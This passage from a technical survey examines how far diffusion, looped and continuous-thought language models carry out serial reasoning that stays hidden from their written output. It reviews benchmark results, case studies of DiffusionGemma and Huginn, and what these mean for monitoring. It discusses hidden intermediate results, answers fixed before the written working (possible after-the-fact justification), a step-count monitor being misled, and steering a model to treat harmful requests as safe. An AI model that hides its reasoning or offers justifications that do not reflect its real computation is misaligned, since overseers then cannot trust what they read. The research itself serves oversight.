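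Some masking patterns are much harder than others. If a text gives two large prime numbers and then their product, predicting the product from the primes takes only multiplication. If the masks cover the primes instead, the model has to factor the product, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on ordinary computers. Kim and colleagues study a less contrived kind of data, in which some tokens are random values and the others indicate whether small groups of these values satisfy a rule. They show that, for a certain range of masking rates, a polynomial-time algorithm often can't recover the hidden values if an unproved prediction from statistical physics holds. The difference is smaller on ordinary text, where their masked model had a loss of 3.171 when it predicted tokens from left to right and 3.245 in random order.

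Training minimises an average over all these patterns, so a model can have a low loss and still be bad at guessing the answer from the prompt alone. The same model may be good at each small step of the calculation when given the earlier steps. Extra diffusion steps can then help it solve problems it can't solve in one pass. Consistent with this, Liu predicts that extra diffusion steps should keep improving results on tasks outside TC⁰ after they have stopped helping on tasks inside it.

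Better training and larger networks let a model answer more questions in its first pass, so further steps matter for fewer questions. But some problems will always need more than one pass, because a network's fixed depth limits what a single pass can compute, however well the network is trained.

### Choosing which positions to fill first

An imperfect model benefits from its steps only if it fills in the easy tokens before the ones that depend on them. In *Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers*, Jiang, Haghtalab and Chen (2025) show that for any logic circuit of depth d, they can construct a diffusion model that produces the same output in d steps. The canvas has one position for each input and gate, and a simple rule unmasks the next layer of the circuit based on which layers are already filled in. The network therefore only has to compute each layer from the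 one before, rather than the output directly from the prompt.

They also show that overwriting lets a model generate a wider range of distributions in a constant number of steps. One example is the uniform distribution over bit strings with an even number of ones. A model can generate it by writing random bits, then replacing each with a 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and a 0 if it doesn't, treating the string as a circle. For instance, 1011 becomes 1100. The number of changes around a circle is always even, so the result always has an even number of ones. A model that can't change its tokens can't generate this distribution in a constant number of steps.

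| Result | Noise | Order of filling | Accuracy required | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svete and Sabharwal | Masks | Random | Exact on every canvas | Nothing beyond AC⁰, however many steps |
| Liu | Gaussian, on vectors | Does not apply | Exact score | Nothing beyond TC⁰ |
| Liu and colleagues | Gaussian, on vectors | Does not apply | Small average score error | Nothing beyond non-uniform TC⁰ if the dimension of the solutions stays bounded |
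| Feng and colleagues | Masks | Random | Error below 1/128 on every canvas | Steps must grow with length for valid sequences from some sources |
| Jiang and colleagues | Masks | Set by a rule | Correct on the canvases that the rule produces | Any circuit of depth d in d steps |

Many practical samplers first fill the positions where the model is most confident. On Sudoku, Kim and colleagues raised a masked model's accuracy from under 7% to almost 90% by replacing random order with a simple adaptive rule, without retraining the model. It also outperformed autoregressive models that had seven times as many parameters and had learned the right order from examples.

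The low score when cells are filled in random order shows how far the network was from perfect approximation. A standard Sudoku has only one solution, so a perfect model would be certain of every empty cell from the start, and its confidence would not help it choose where to begin. The imperfect model's confidence is useful because it tends to be higher where the visible digits leave few options, and filling those cells makes the next ones easier.

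Confidence, however, is not always a good guide to which tokens to fill in first. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compares confidence-based order with strict left-to-right order on reasoning tasks, both with 256 steps for up to 256 tokens. The two do about equally well with one attempt per problem. With more attempts, left-to-right order improves more, and it solves most of the problems that confidence-based order solves, plus others. This may be because confidence-based sampling postpones the uncertain words where an argument could go in different directions. By the time it fills them in, the surrounding text may already have settled the direction. Since both orders used the same number of steps, the difference shows that a model can have plenty of serial steps and still use them in a poor order.

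Researchers have also begun to train policies that choose which positions to unmask. *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies* (2025) argues that some orders are better than the confidence-based one, and uses reinforcement learning to search for them with a small network that scores the positions. *Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that policies trained by reinforcement learning match and sometimes beat hand-designed rules. However, the method needs a separate policy for each balance between accuracy and speed, and its policies don't learn to remask tokens, so they lack the overwriting that the planner in the equivalence proof uses.

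Much of this work aims to reduce the number of steps. *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?* (2026) finds that policies of up to 7.5 million parameters speed up generation once they save more than about 10% of the passes. If a policy does this by filling more positions per step, the model has fewer chances to build on its own results. The paper also notes that earlier policies differed in size, training labels and inputs all at once, so their results don't show whether access to the model's hidden states helps a policy. If a policy does use hidden states, the order in which it fills positions could reflect information that the tokens on the canvas don't contain.

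### Rewarding the outcome

Reinforcement learning can also change the diffusion model itself. If the reward depends on the final answer, the model no longer has to assign the right probabilities to every masked token. An early canvas that is unlikely as text can earn a higher reward than a more natural one if it leads to a correct answer. A model trained this way does not meet the assumption of perfect approximation, and a model that runs diffusion on vectors would fall under the exception Liu and colleagues make for other training objectives. DiffusionGemma's second training stage includes reinforcement learning, and its sampler selects positions by entropy, so neither assumption behind the limit for masked models describes it well.

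Even without a limit, the model may not learn longer calculations. Reinforcement learning could teach it to use its early steps as working space, or to reach the answer sooner. Distilling a sampler to run in fewer steps favours the second outcome.

Looped models don't have to match the data at every stage. Their loss applies to the prediction after the last loop, so an earlier state can hold partial results without giving the right answer. The contrast with diffusion is weaker for Huginn, because its training draws a random number of loops. Any early loop could be the last, so training somewhat rewards good early predictions. If training required perfect predictions after every possible number of loops, including one, the same argument would apply to Huginn, and further loops would add nothing.

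This freedom also means that a looped model gets no guidance on its intermediate steps, and Svete and Sabharwal warn that it could use its loops poorly or not at all.

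## How far looped and continuous-thought models use their depth

In one of the failed training runs before Huginn, Geiping and colleagues found that their looped model predicted text equally well with one loop and with 32. Early in training, it had learned not to use the state from the previous loop. It therefore used almost none of its serial depth, even though it had much the same depth available as the released model. They fixed this by changing how the model normalises its hidden states and lowering the learning rate.

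A trained model may therefore not use all the depth its design allows. If accuracy rises with the number of loops or thoughts, the later passes do something useful, although they may only be cleaning up a rough first state. Researchers can also look for intermediate results by decoding the hidden states. If these results appear in the order the calculation needs them, the model has probably computed them step by step, but it may still not rely on them for its answer. To check that, researchers have to alter a state and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

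### Small models on artificial tasks

The clearest evidence in favour of looping comes from small models trained on artificial problems. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi and colleagues at Google compared a network of k layers looped L times with two ordinary networks. One had k layers and ran them once, so it had as many parameters as the looped network. The other had kL separate layers, which gave it the same depth as the looped network but L times as many parameters. They used three tasks:

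- Addition: the model adds up to 32 three-digit numbers and gives the total directly, without written working.
- Hops: the model receives 256 letters from an alphabet of four. It starts at the last letter, finds the previous place where that letter occurred, moves to the letter just after it, and repeats this up to 32 times. In c b d a c b a, for example, the first hop goes from the final a to the second c, and the next goes to the first b.
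- i-GSM: the model solves symbolic versions of school mathematics problems, in which quantities depend on one another through up to four levels of arithmetic modulo 7.

| Task | Layers run once | Same number of layers, looped | Ordinary network of equal depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 1 layer: 0.0% | 1 layer, 12 loops: 99.6% | 12 layers: 100% |
| Adding 32 numbers | 2 layers: 38.8% | 2 layers, 6 loops: 99.5% | 12 layers: 100% |
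| 32 hops | 1 layer: 49.0% | 1 layer, 6 loops: 99.5% | 6 layers: 99.6% |
| i-GSM | 1 layer: 24.5% | 1 layer, 8 loops: 73.2% | 8 layers: 73.2% |
| i-GSM | 2 layers: 54.0% | 2 layers, 4 loops: 73.6% | 8 layers: 73.2% |

A single layer run twelve times adds 32 numbers almost as reliably as twelve separate layers. In the hop task, the looped model also seems to have learned an efficient method. If each pass followed one hop, six passes would cover only six of the 32 hops, so the model presumably combines hops, for instance by doubling the distance it covers with each pass.

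On i-GSM, a one-layer model scored 24.5%, 52.3%, 69.9% and 73.2% when looped one, two, four and eight times. Most of the improvement came by the fourth loop, and an ordinary four-layer network scored 71.3%. More depth helped until it roughly matched what the problems required, but added little beyond that.

These results show that a model can be trained to use its loops on a task that a shallow network can't solve. Training on ordinary text encourages this less, because many tokens are easy to predict without long calculations. Saunshi and colleagues therefore also trained language models with 24 layers and a billion parameters, and compared them with smaller networks of 4 to 12 layers looped to the same depth. The looped models predicted text less well than the 24-layer models, but they came much closer on reasoning tasks and sometimes did better. Accuracy on downstream tasks grew roughly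 with the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of depth added about the same amount, and reasoning tasks benefited most.

### Huginn's accuracy by loop count

Huginn is larger than these models. On GSM8K, its accuracy rises steeply over the first loops and then levels off. How far it uses its depth depends heavily on whether it may write out its working. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prevented this in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* by prompting the model to give only the final answer.

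| Loops | Layers when unfolded | GSM8K with written working | GSM8K, answer only (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 1.59% | 3.11% |
| 8 | 36 | 31.61% | 4.47% |
| 32 | 132 | 41.77% | 4.93% |
| 64 | 260 | 42.15% | 4.70% |

When Huginn writes out its working, going from four loops to eight raises its accuracy by 30 points. This gain doesn't measure reasoning alone, because the first few loops also have to clear the noise from the model's starting state, and the model was rarely trained to stop after only four loops.

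With eight loops, Huginn reaches about three quarters of its accuracy at 32 loops. Eight loops unfold to 36 layers, an unremarkable depth for an ordinary language model. Going from 8 to 32 loops adds 96 layers and ten points of accuracy. Doubling the loops to 64 adds another 0.38 points, or about five of the 1,319 test questions, which is well within chance variation.

The plateau shows only that extra loops don't help Huginn on this benchmark, and the model might still use more than 32 loops elsewhere. When it writes out a solution, each token needs only a small part of the calculation, because the earlier steps are already in the text. Geiping and colleagues also found that the plateau depends on how many worked examples the prompt contains. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, around 20 with one example,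 and around 32 with 25 to 50. The model evidently uses more loops when it has more text to draw on.

However, looped models don't always use more loops on problems that seem to need more steps. In another experiment, Geiping and colleagues let Huginn stop looping once its predictions had almost stopped changing. It stopped sooner on high-school mathematics than on questions about logical fallacies or moral scenarios. If the loops mainly carried out chains of dependent steps, one might expect mathematics to take more loops.

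Huginn does much worse without written working. At 256 loops, the most Lu and colleagues tried, its accuracy was 4.62%, slightly lower than at 32. When it can write out its reasoning, it scores 38.13%, or 24.87% if the answer has to be in exactly the required format. In this model, more than a hundred hidden layers per token clearly don't make up for the lack of a few lines of written working. Huginn might do better if it were trained to answer without written working, though, since here it was only prompted to.

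Geiping and colleagues tested the value of looping more directly by training a twin of Huginn that ran the recurrent block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, the twin scored 2.20% on GSM8K with written working, and Huginn scored 10.24%. By the end of training, Huginn scored 42.08% with 32 loops but got nothing right with one, so almost all of its improvement depended on repeating the block.

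The twin used far less computation per token, so this comparison doesn't show whether looping is as good as adding separate layers. Geiping and colleagues say that looping helped more on harder tasks, such as the ARC questions, than on recalling scientific facts. Their figures clearly support this only on GSM8K. The gain was 2.2 points on the harder ARC questions, but 7.4 on SciQ, their example of a recall test.

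### Loops that settle into a cycle

One explanation for the plateau is that Huginn's state stops changing. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 loops on 256 GSM8K questions and measured how far each layer's output was from its value in the last loop. Huginn, the 770-million-parameter Parcae, and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model all settled quickly. Ouro, a 1.4-billion-parameter model released in 2025, kept drifting.

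A fixed point is a state that a block of layers leaves unchanged. Each layer inside the block may still change the state, as long as the last one restores it. Suppose that running layers 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a state x gives x again. Then running layers 2, 3, 4 and 1 on the output of layer 1 gives that same output again. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point, and every loop passes through the same four states. Once this happens, more loops add nothing to the calculation, although they still increase the design's opaque serial depth.

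The repeated input helps to explain why this happens. Blayney and colleagues write one loop as

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B e + (nonlinear terms)

where xₜ is the state after t loops and e is the input that enters again each time. The spectral radius of the matrix A indicates by what factor repeated multiplication eventually shrinks or stretches the state. It is 0.48 for the converted Llama. After ten loops, 0.48¹⁰ is about 0.0006, so hardly anything from the original state survives along this path. Without the repeated input, A is simply the identity matrix and nothing fades. This is only part of the explanation, because the nonlinear terms can also carry information, and the formula doesn't strictly apply to Huginn or Ouro, which normalise the state as they go.

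Settling doesn't rule out step-by-step reasoning, because a program also stops changing once it has finished its calculation. The parity calculation would do the same once it had reduced its string to a single digit. If the loops carry out reasoning steps, harder problems should take more loops to settle. Huginn plateaus later when it is given more worked examples, which suggests that this happens to some extent, but a longer prompt doesn't necessarily require a longer chain of dependent steps.

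Before they settle, most of these models behave more like an ordinary network run repeatedly than like one very deep network. An ordinary transformer works in stages. Earlier layers tend to gather information from other positions, middle layers produce the most useful general representations, and later layers turn these into a prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues found that looped models repeat these stages within each loop rather than spreading them over all the loops. Ouro and Parcae learned this pattern during pre-training from scratch, while the converted Llama kept the stages of the original model.

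Huginn is a partial exception, because it gathers information differently from any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues know of. They attribute this to its repeated normalisation. They also trained simple classifiers to answer multiple-choice questions from its hidden states, and these improved greatly over roughly the first ten loops and then levelled off. Huginn's early loops thus make its representation of the text more useful, but this could be gradual refinement rather than a sequence of different reasoning steps.

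The effect of running a model for more loops than it was trained with depends on whether the model settles. According to Blayney and colleagues, earlier work found that extra loops harm Ouro but leave Huginn's performance constant or improve it. In small versions of Parcae, they tested the link between settling and the effect of extra loops by replacing A with a single number and training with at most 16 loops. When the models ran for longer, their predictions stayed about as good with a value of 0.25 but got worse with a value of 1. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that performance typically peaks at a certain number of loops and then falls sharply.

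So a stable model eventually gains nothing from more loops, and an unstable one may lose accuracy. Running more loops won't necessarily make either model reason for longer. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

### Looking for intermediate results in Huginn

Lu and colleagues looked directly for reasoning steps inside Huginn. They gave it 2,000 small problems such as (9 + 8) × 2 and had it answer without writing out its working, using 16 loops. It got 19% right. From these they selected 67 questions in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits, such as 2 × 3 + 1, where the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7.

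They then decoded the state after each loop into a ranking of the whole vocabulary. If the model first multiplied and then added, 6 should rise towards the top of the ranking before 7 does. Instead, both rose quickly in the first few loops, and 7 was usually ahead of 6. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, which might mean the model was checking its answer against the intermediate result. Lu and colleagues did not investigate this further and concluded there was little evidence of a hidden chain of thought.

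This is fairly weak evidence against one. Lu and colleagues show that the result depends on the decoding method. After the last layer of the recurrent block, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships". When they ran the same vector through Huginn's coda first, they got digits. Both methods could miss a partial result stored in some other form. The problems may also be too easy to require several loops, since a few layers might be enough to work out 2 × 3 + 1 or recall the answer. Longer problems would be a better test, but Huginn already gets most of these short ones wrong. Lu and colleagues suggest activation patching, which replaces part of a hidden state with the corresponding part from another run to see what changes.

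### COCONUT and the search hypothesis

Researchers have made a stronger claim of hidden reasoning for COCONUT, and a more direct attempt to refute it. Hao and colleagues report that continuous thoughts improved accuracy on GSM8K. On two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA, COCONUT or its variants did better than written chain of thought and generated far fewer tokens.

Hao and colleagues' main evidence comes from ProsQA, a set of puzzles they designed. Each puzzle describes a network of categories, and the model has to find a valid path of up to six steps through it. Suppose Tom is a dax, every dax is both a wug and a fep, and only feps lead to the category in the question. A model that reasons in writing has to name either "wug" or "fep" next, and if it picks "wug" it may not recover. The GPT-2 model that Hao and colleagues trained to reason in writing often invented links or arrived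 at the wrong category.

Hao and colleagues propose that a continuous thought, which is a single vector, can represent both "wug" and "fep", and that later thoughts drop the branches that lead nowhere. This would be a breadth-first search, which explores all the options at one level before moving to the next. To look for this kind of search, they stopped the continuous thoughts partway and had the model write the remaining steps in words. They also ran the same trained model with zero to six thoughts, and its accuracy rose with the number of thoughts.

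Other researchers have since shown in theory that continuous thoughts can carry several paths at once. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) summarises one such result about deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. The number of continuous thoughts only has to grow in proportion to the size of the graph, while a written chain may need a number of tokens that grows with the square of that size. As with the theorems about diffusion, COCONUT's training may not find the weights this requires.

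The ProsQA results may have simpler explanations than search. COCONUT spent at least 20 of its 50 training epochs in the final stage, where thoughts replace all the written steps. Its most recent training therefore used six thoughts, which could explain part of the rise in accuracy. Decoding several candidates from a thought doesn't prove that the model is searching either. Any language model gives some probability to several words when the next one is uncertain, without following up the consequences of each.

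An intervention can better distinguish between these possibilities. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, some to reason in writing and some to reason with five continuous thoughts. They then had each model answer questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, using its reasoning from a different question.

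Replacing a model's written reasoning with reasoning from an unrelated question lowered accuracy sharply, from 62.8% to 43.4% for Llama 3 8B and from 70.5% to 23.7% for Falcon 3 7B. When continuous thoughts were swapped in the same way, Llama's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0% and Falcon's from 74.4% to 71.0%. The continuous thoughts had some effect, since swapping them changed between 8% and 23% of the answers, depending on the model. But the models answered about as accurately with thoughts from an unrelated question as with their own.

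In a second test, Zhang and colleagues shifted the hidden vectors in a direction that should make the model treat a harmful request as safe. With Llama 3, this worked in 50% of cases when they changed the written reasoning and 5% when they changed the continuous thoughts. The difference was small with Qwen 2.5, 11.9% against 9.6%. They also report that COCONUT tends to rely on shortcuts, such as exploiting an uneven distribution of correct answer letters. They conclude that its thoughts are placeholders rather than steps of reasoning.

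That conclusion goes further than the swapping experiment supports. Many MMLU questions test knowledge, which a model can recall without several steps of reasoning. The models had also learned to use continuous thoughts on logic puzzles, and that training did not particularly encourage useful continuous thoughts on exam questions. Written reasoning can also influence the answer by naming a wrong one outright, which a vector may be unable to do. A similar swap on ProsQA would be a much fairer test of the search hypothesis. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that a model reasons in its continuous thoughts just because it produces them.

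Training on thoughts might improve a model's weights even if the thoughts do little when the model is used. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) argues for this kind of explanation in chess, using causal tests of the common assumption that a model uses its thoughts as a scratchpad.

### Catching up with written reasoning

Continuous-thought methods also fall further behind written reasoning as models grow. Fan and colleagues compared them on GSM8K after training on 385,000 problems with short worked solutions. They tested CODI, which imitates the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in writing, both on its own and combined with SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT adds a second network during training to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding thought. The table also includes LOTUS, the looped padded transformer they developed to close the gap.

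| Base model | Answer only | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS | Written chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 44.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 28.8% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 38.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 71.5% |

Fan and colleagues see two problems with the older methods. They produce their thoughts one after another, which is slow, and the training signal doesn't tie the thoughts closely enough to the steps of a solution. LOTUS addresses both:

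1. It inserts 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25. Each block corresponds to one step of the written solution, and 99% of GSM8K solutions have at most six steps.
2. It runs the whole language model over all the blanks together in six loops. Each loop adds the previous hidden states h to the embeddings E of the blanks, so hₜ = f(E + hₜ₋₁), with the question always in view.
3. During training, it converts the final hidden state at each blank into a prediction and compares it with the token at that place in the written solution. A second loss grades the final answer.
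4. In use, it skips the conversion and writes the answer directly from the hidden states.

The third step resembles masked diffusion, since the model has to predict every token of a hidden solution separately, as LLaDA does when the whole canvas is masked. But LOTUS can loop six times before it makes these predictions, and it never samples the solution, so it can't choose tokens that are inconsistent with each other.

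With the larger Llama model, LOTUS took 133 milliseconds for its hidden reasoning, compared with 339 for the written version. When the training solutions were in full sentences, the times were 141 and 964 milliseconds, and accuracy was about equal, at 68.1% for LOTUS and 68.4% for the written version. LOTUS averaged slightly higher on three other sets of mathematics problems, 63.9% against 62.1%. Its lead came from the two easier sets, while the written version was ahead on GSM-Hard, by 17.0% to 16.0%.

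LOTUS depends on its loops much more clearly than Huginn does when Huginn answers without writing out its reasoning. Fan and colleagues varied the number of loops both in training and in the finished model.

| Loops | Model trained with six loops | Separate model trained with this number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.7% | not tested |
| 2 | 40.0% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 63.5% | 52.6% |
| 5 | 68.7% | 68.1% |
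| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 7 | 69.3% | not tested |

The separately trained models exaggerate the effect. The one trained with two loops scored 14.6%, far below the 38.3% of a model trained to answer directly, so its training must have gone wrong. The model trained with six loops is more informative because its weights stay the same whatever the number of loops run. It improves with every loop up to the sixth, though here too, stopping early cuts short a process that always ran to the end in training. Fan and colleagues give only overall accuracy for each loop count. Finding that five-step problems need more loops than two-step problems would be better evidence that the loops carry out successive steps.

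Width matters as well as depth. With one blank per step instead of 25, a model trained with six loops reached only 49.7%.

The training signal on the written steps accounts for only part of the improvement. When Fan and colleagues applied the training signal only to the final answer, the same looped design still reached 63.3%, 25 points more than the answer-only model. A looped model can therefore learn to use its extra computation without guidance on what the intermediate states should contain.

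Those states are also much harder to read. In the full version of LOTUS, the most likely token at a blank position matches the written solution 70.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% without the training signal on the steps. This measure would miss a correct intermediate result stored at a different position, so it may understate how much the states contain. But the model trained without that signal still did useful computation between the question and the answer, and little of it was readable at the positions where the full version shows its steps.

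## How far diffusion models compute across denoising steps

LOTUS becomes more accurate with every loop up to the sixth, while Huginn gets most of its benefit from the first eight of its 32 loops. Researchers have run similar tests on diffusion models by changing the number of denoising steps, and have also looked for intermediate results on the canvas as it changes from step to step. Diffusion models sometimes build on what they wrote in an earlier step, but on many problems the later steps add little to the answer. The most direct test of hidden reasoning forbids the model to write out its working, and Engels and colleagues list it as an open problem for DiffusionGemma.

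### One canvas or many

The DiffusionGemma team reports that responses to AIME 2026, a set of competition mathematics problems, average 6,445 tokens, which fill about 25 of the model's 256-token canvases and take about 391 forward passes. Those passes form a chain much longer than 48 steps, but most of it is visible because each new canvas receives only the finished text of the earlier ones. The model therefore reasons autoregressively from one canvas to the next, about 200 words at a time. A reader can follow this text much like an ordinary chain of thought, so only the steps within a single canvas can contain hidden serial computation.

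A high AIME score is therefore not evidence that the model computes much across its denoising steps. DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time with the same weights, which allows a better comparison. The table gives its scores in both modes, with and without the "thinking" it normally writes before a response.

| Benchmark | Diffusion, thinking | Diffusion, no thinking | One token at a time, thinking | One token at a time, no thinking |
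|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 69.1% | 50.8% | 84.2% | 57.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2% | 64.6% | 79.8% | 67.2% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1% | 60.6% | 71.4% | 58.3% |
| GSM8K | 96.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Average tokens written, seven benchmarks | 4,001 | 829 | 5,184 | 1,025 |

The diffusion mode beats the autoregressive mode only on LiveCodeBench without thinking, though it might be expected to do better if the denoising steps added a lot of useful hidden reasoning. One reason may be that it does much less serial computation overall, since about 20 tokens share each pass, while autoregressive mode uses one pass per token. The comparison isn't entirely fair to diffusion, because the model began as an autoregressive one, had fairly short diffusion training, and writes less in diffusion mode. But whatever the model computes within a canvas doesn't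 make up for these disadvantages.

### Accuracy by number of steps

The DiffusionGemma team also reports that, with early stopping switched off, the model's average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench rises steadily up to 48 denoising steps and only a little after that.

Before its second training stage, the model kept improving up to 192 steps for 256 tokens. At that setting it settles little more than one token per step, so it works much like an autoregressive model that can write its tokens in any order. The second stage rewarded good responses and trained the model to produce them in fewer steps. It raised the combined score by 10 points, while tokens per pass rose from 5 to nearly 20 and responses became almost half as long. In this case, training mostly taught the model to finish sooner rather than to spread longer calculations over its steps.

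The earlier version scored badly with only 48 denoising steps, but this doesn't show that it needed more steps to reason. It often began a sound argument and then kept repeating the same few tokens. This repetition lowers the score whether or not the problem requires a long calculation.

With early stopping on, the number of steps depends on the task. In thinking mode, the model averages about 9 steps per canvas on GSM8K and on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. It averages about 14 on LiveCodeBench and 17 on competition problems from Codeforces. The DiffusionGemma team presents this as the model adapting its computation to task difficulty.

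However, the number of steps matches difficulty only loosely. The model takes 13.0 steps and scores 97.4% on IFEval, which tests whether it follows instructions about things like format. On the much harder BIG-Bench Extra Hard, it takes 11.9 steps and scores 47.6%. The sampler stops when the predictions are certain and stable, so a text that could be worded in many ways may take more steps than a hard problem with a predictable layout.

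In an extreme example, DiffusionGemma originally used about 41 steps per canvas on Sudoku and solved none of the puzzles. After fine-tuning on Sudoku, it solved 84.4% of them in fewer than 11 steps. The original model's many steps reflected uncertainty and did not improve its accuracy. A monitor that treated a high step count as a sign of deep reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the original model reasoned more deeply than the fine-tuned one.

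### Answers that settle early

Another way to test whether later steps matter is to check when the right answer first appears. LLaDA guesses every masked token at each step, so its guesses can contain the right answer long before the sampler fills it in. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded when LLaDA's top guesses first matched the correct answers to GSM8K problems. They used a canvas of 256 tokens and counted only the runs that ended with the right answer.

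| How the sampler chose positions | Prompt | Correct answer seen by 25% of steps | By 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| By confidence, in blocks of 32 | Ordinary | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| By confidence, in blocks of 32 | With "Answer:" added | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| At random, over the whole canvas | Ordinary | 88.5% | 97.2% |

When the sampler fills positions at random, the model's top guess is nearly always the right answer while about three quarters of the positions are still masked. Most of the remaining steps fill in text around an answer the model already favours. With blocks of 32 positions, the sampler finishes each block before starting the next, so much of the written working is in place before the model reaches the answer. The right answer then usually appears in the second half of the run, which is consistent with the model using its working.

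The "Answer:" prompt complicates this reading. Li and colleagues added it to mark where the answer should go, and the share of answers seen by a quarter of the way through denoising rose from 7.9% to 59.7%. The prompt gives no information about the answer, so in many runs without the prompt, the model may have been able to work out the number early and been uncertain mainly about where to put it.

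These percentages probably overstate how early the model reaches its final answer. A guess counts from the first time it is right, even if it changes later, although Li and colleagues found that answer tokens change much less often than the rest of the text. Excluding runs that ended with a wrong answer also removes the problems where a longer calculation might have helped most. The random and confidence-based runs may have solved different problems, so differences in difficulty could explain part of the gap between them.

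The early answers are reliable enough to let a model stop refining early. Li and colleagues' method, Prophet, measures the gap between the two highest-scoring candidates at the answer's positions and fills in all the remaining tokens at once when the gap is large enough. This cut the number of steps by up to a factor of 3.4 on LLaDA and Dream with little loss of quality. *Just on Time* (2026) describes a similar method that stops refining each token individually when its prediction looks stable. Both methods work well only if the last steps rarely change the answer.

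This is partly good news for monitoring, because it is evidence against long hidden calculations across the denoising steps, at least on school mathematics. But if the model settles on an answer before it writes the working, the working may be a justification made up afterwards. Engels and colleagues list as an open question how often DiffusionGemma does this.

### DiffusionGemma's case studies

Engels and colleagues recorded DiffusionGemma's predictions at each denoising step on individual prompts. They chose interesting examples, which show what the model can do, but they don't know how often it behaves the same way on other prompts.

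In the clearest example of revision, they asked how many square numbers there are between 400 and 800, and told the model to give its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. An autoregressive model that obeyed would have to commit to a number before it had written any working. DiffusionGemma's predictions developed as follows:

1. At step 3, they were split about equally between a text with a one-digit answer and a text with a two-digit answer. The most likely two-digit answer was 12.
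2. By step 4, the model had settled on one digit. Its top prediction was 9, with moderate confidence.
3. Over the next three steps, it filled in the reasoning further along the canvas, including the square roots of 400 and 800.
4. By step 7, it had changed the 9 to an 8, with much higher confidence.

The correct answer is 8, because the squares run from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784. Counting 400 would make it 9, so the model may have made its final correction just by dropping an endpoint. Still, the correction came after the model had worked out the roots, as we would expect if it was using them. To confirm that it used the roots, someone would have to change them on the canvas and see whether the answer changed to match.

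The DiffusionGemma team gives a similar example, in which the model has to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and again give the answer first. DiffusionGemma's top prediction changed from −1 to −15 and then to the correct answer, −25, and the whole response took five steps. The autoregressive Gemma 4 also began with −1 but couldn't revise it, so it worked through the problem and added a correction at the end. Since both models began with the same wrong guess, a single pass was probably not enough for either, and DiffusionGemma did the remaining computation in its later passes. In both examples, however, DiffusionGemma's finished text includes the working, so a reader would see the calculation but not the wrong first guess or the order in which the model wrote the text.

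The split between one and two digits suggests that the model was holding two versions of the whole sentence at step 3, because a second digit would push every later token along by one place. Engels and colleagues compare this to beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and drops the worse ones as it goes. It also resembles the search that Hao and colleagues proposed for COCONUT. But the two versions here differed mainly in spacing. Engels and colleagues think DiffusionGemma might also hold two texts with quite different meanings, but they found no convincing example.

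#### A digit that disappears

The example closest to hidden reasoning is a sequence in which the model must calculate each term from earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and replace any 3 in the units position with "Gold". With the ordinary Fibonacci numbers, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model has to use 13 to calculate 21, but it can't leave 13 in its response.

When DiffusionGemma got this right, it often wrote the 3 first, filled in the later terms, and replaced the 3 with "Gold" once those terms had stopped changing. So an intermediate result appeared on the canvas but not in the finished text. According to Engels and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro, an autoregressive model, can't do this task without a chain of thought.

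They call the 3 causally necessary for the later terms. Their evidence is the order in which the predictions appeared, which is suggestive but doesn't rule out other explanations. For instance, the model might have recalculated the term from its neighbours at each step instead of relying on the written 3. Patching activations across denoising steps could help settle this, and they list it as an experiment still to be done. The example does show that the finished text can leave out a step, but a single hidden digit is much simpler than a hidden plan.

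#### Early answers that stick

On some prompts that asked for the answer first, Engels and colleagues saw DiffusionGemma settle on an answer before its reasoning was stable and then fail to correct it. This was common, but not limited to cases where a correction would have shifted all the following tokens. In the sequence task, "Gold" sometimes rose to second or third place in the predictions but never replaced the 3. Engels and colleagues suggest that early high-probability predictions are especially hard to undo, and that the model may need to stay uncertain about an answer until it finishes reasoning.

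Lock-in also makes the experiments on early answers harder to interpret. An answer may stop changing because the model has finished the calculation, or because the surrounding tokens have made it too hard to change. Li and colleagues excluded wrong final answers, so their figures don't show how often mistakes settle early.

#### What the model can foresee

Some of the case studies show planning within a single pass. When asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences, DiffusionGemma predicted with near certainty after one step that every position beyond the 55th would be padding (the filler that follows the end of a response). The finished response had 50 tokens.

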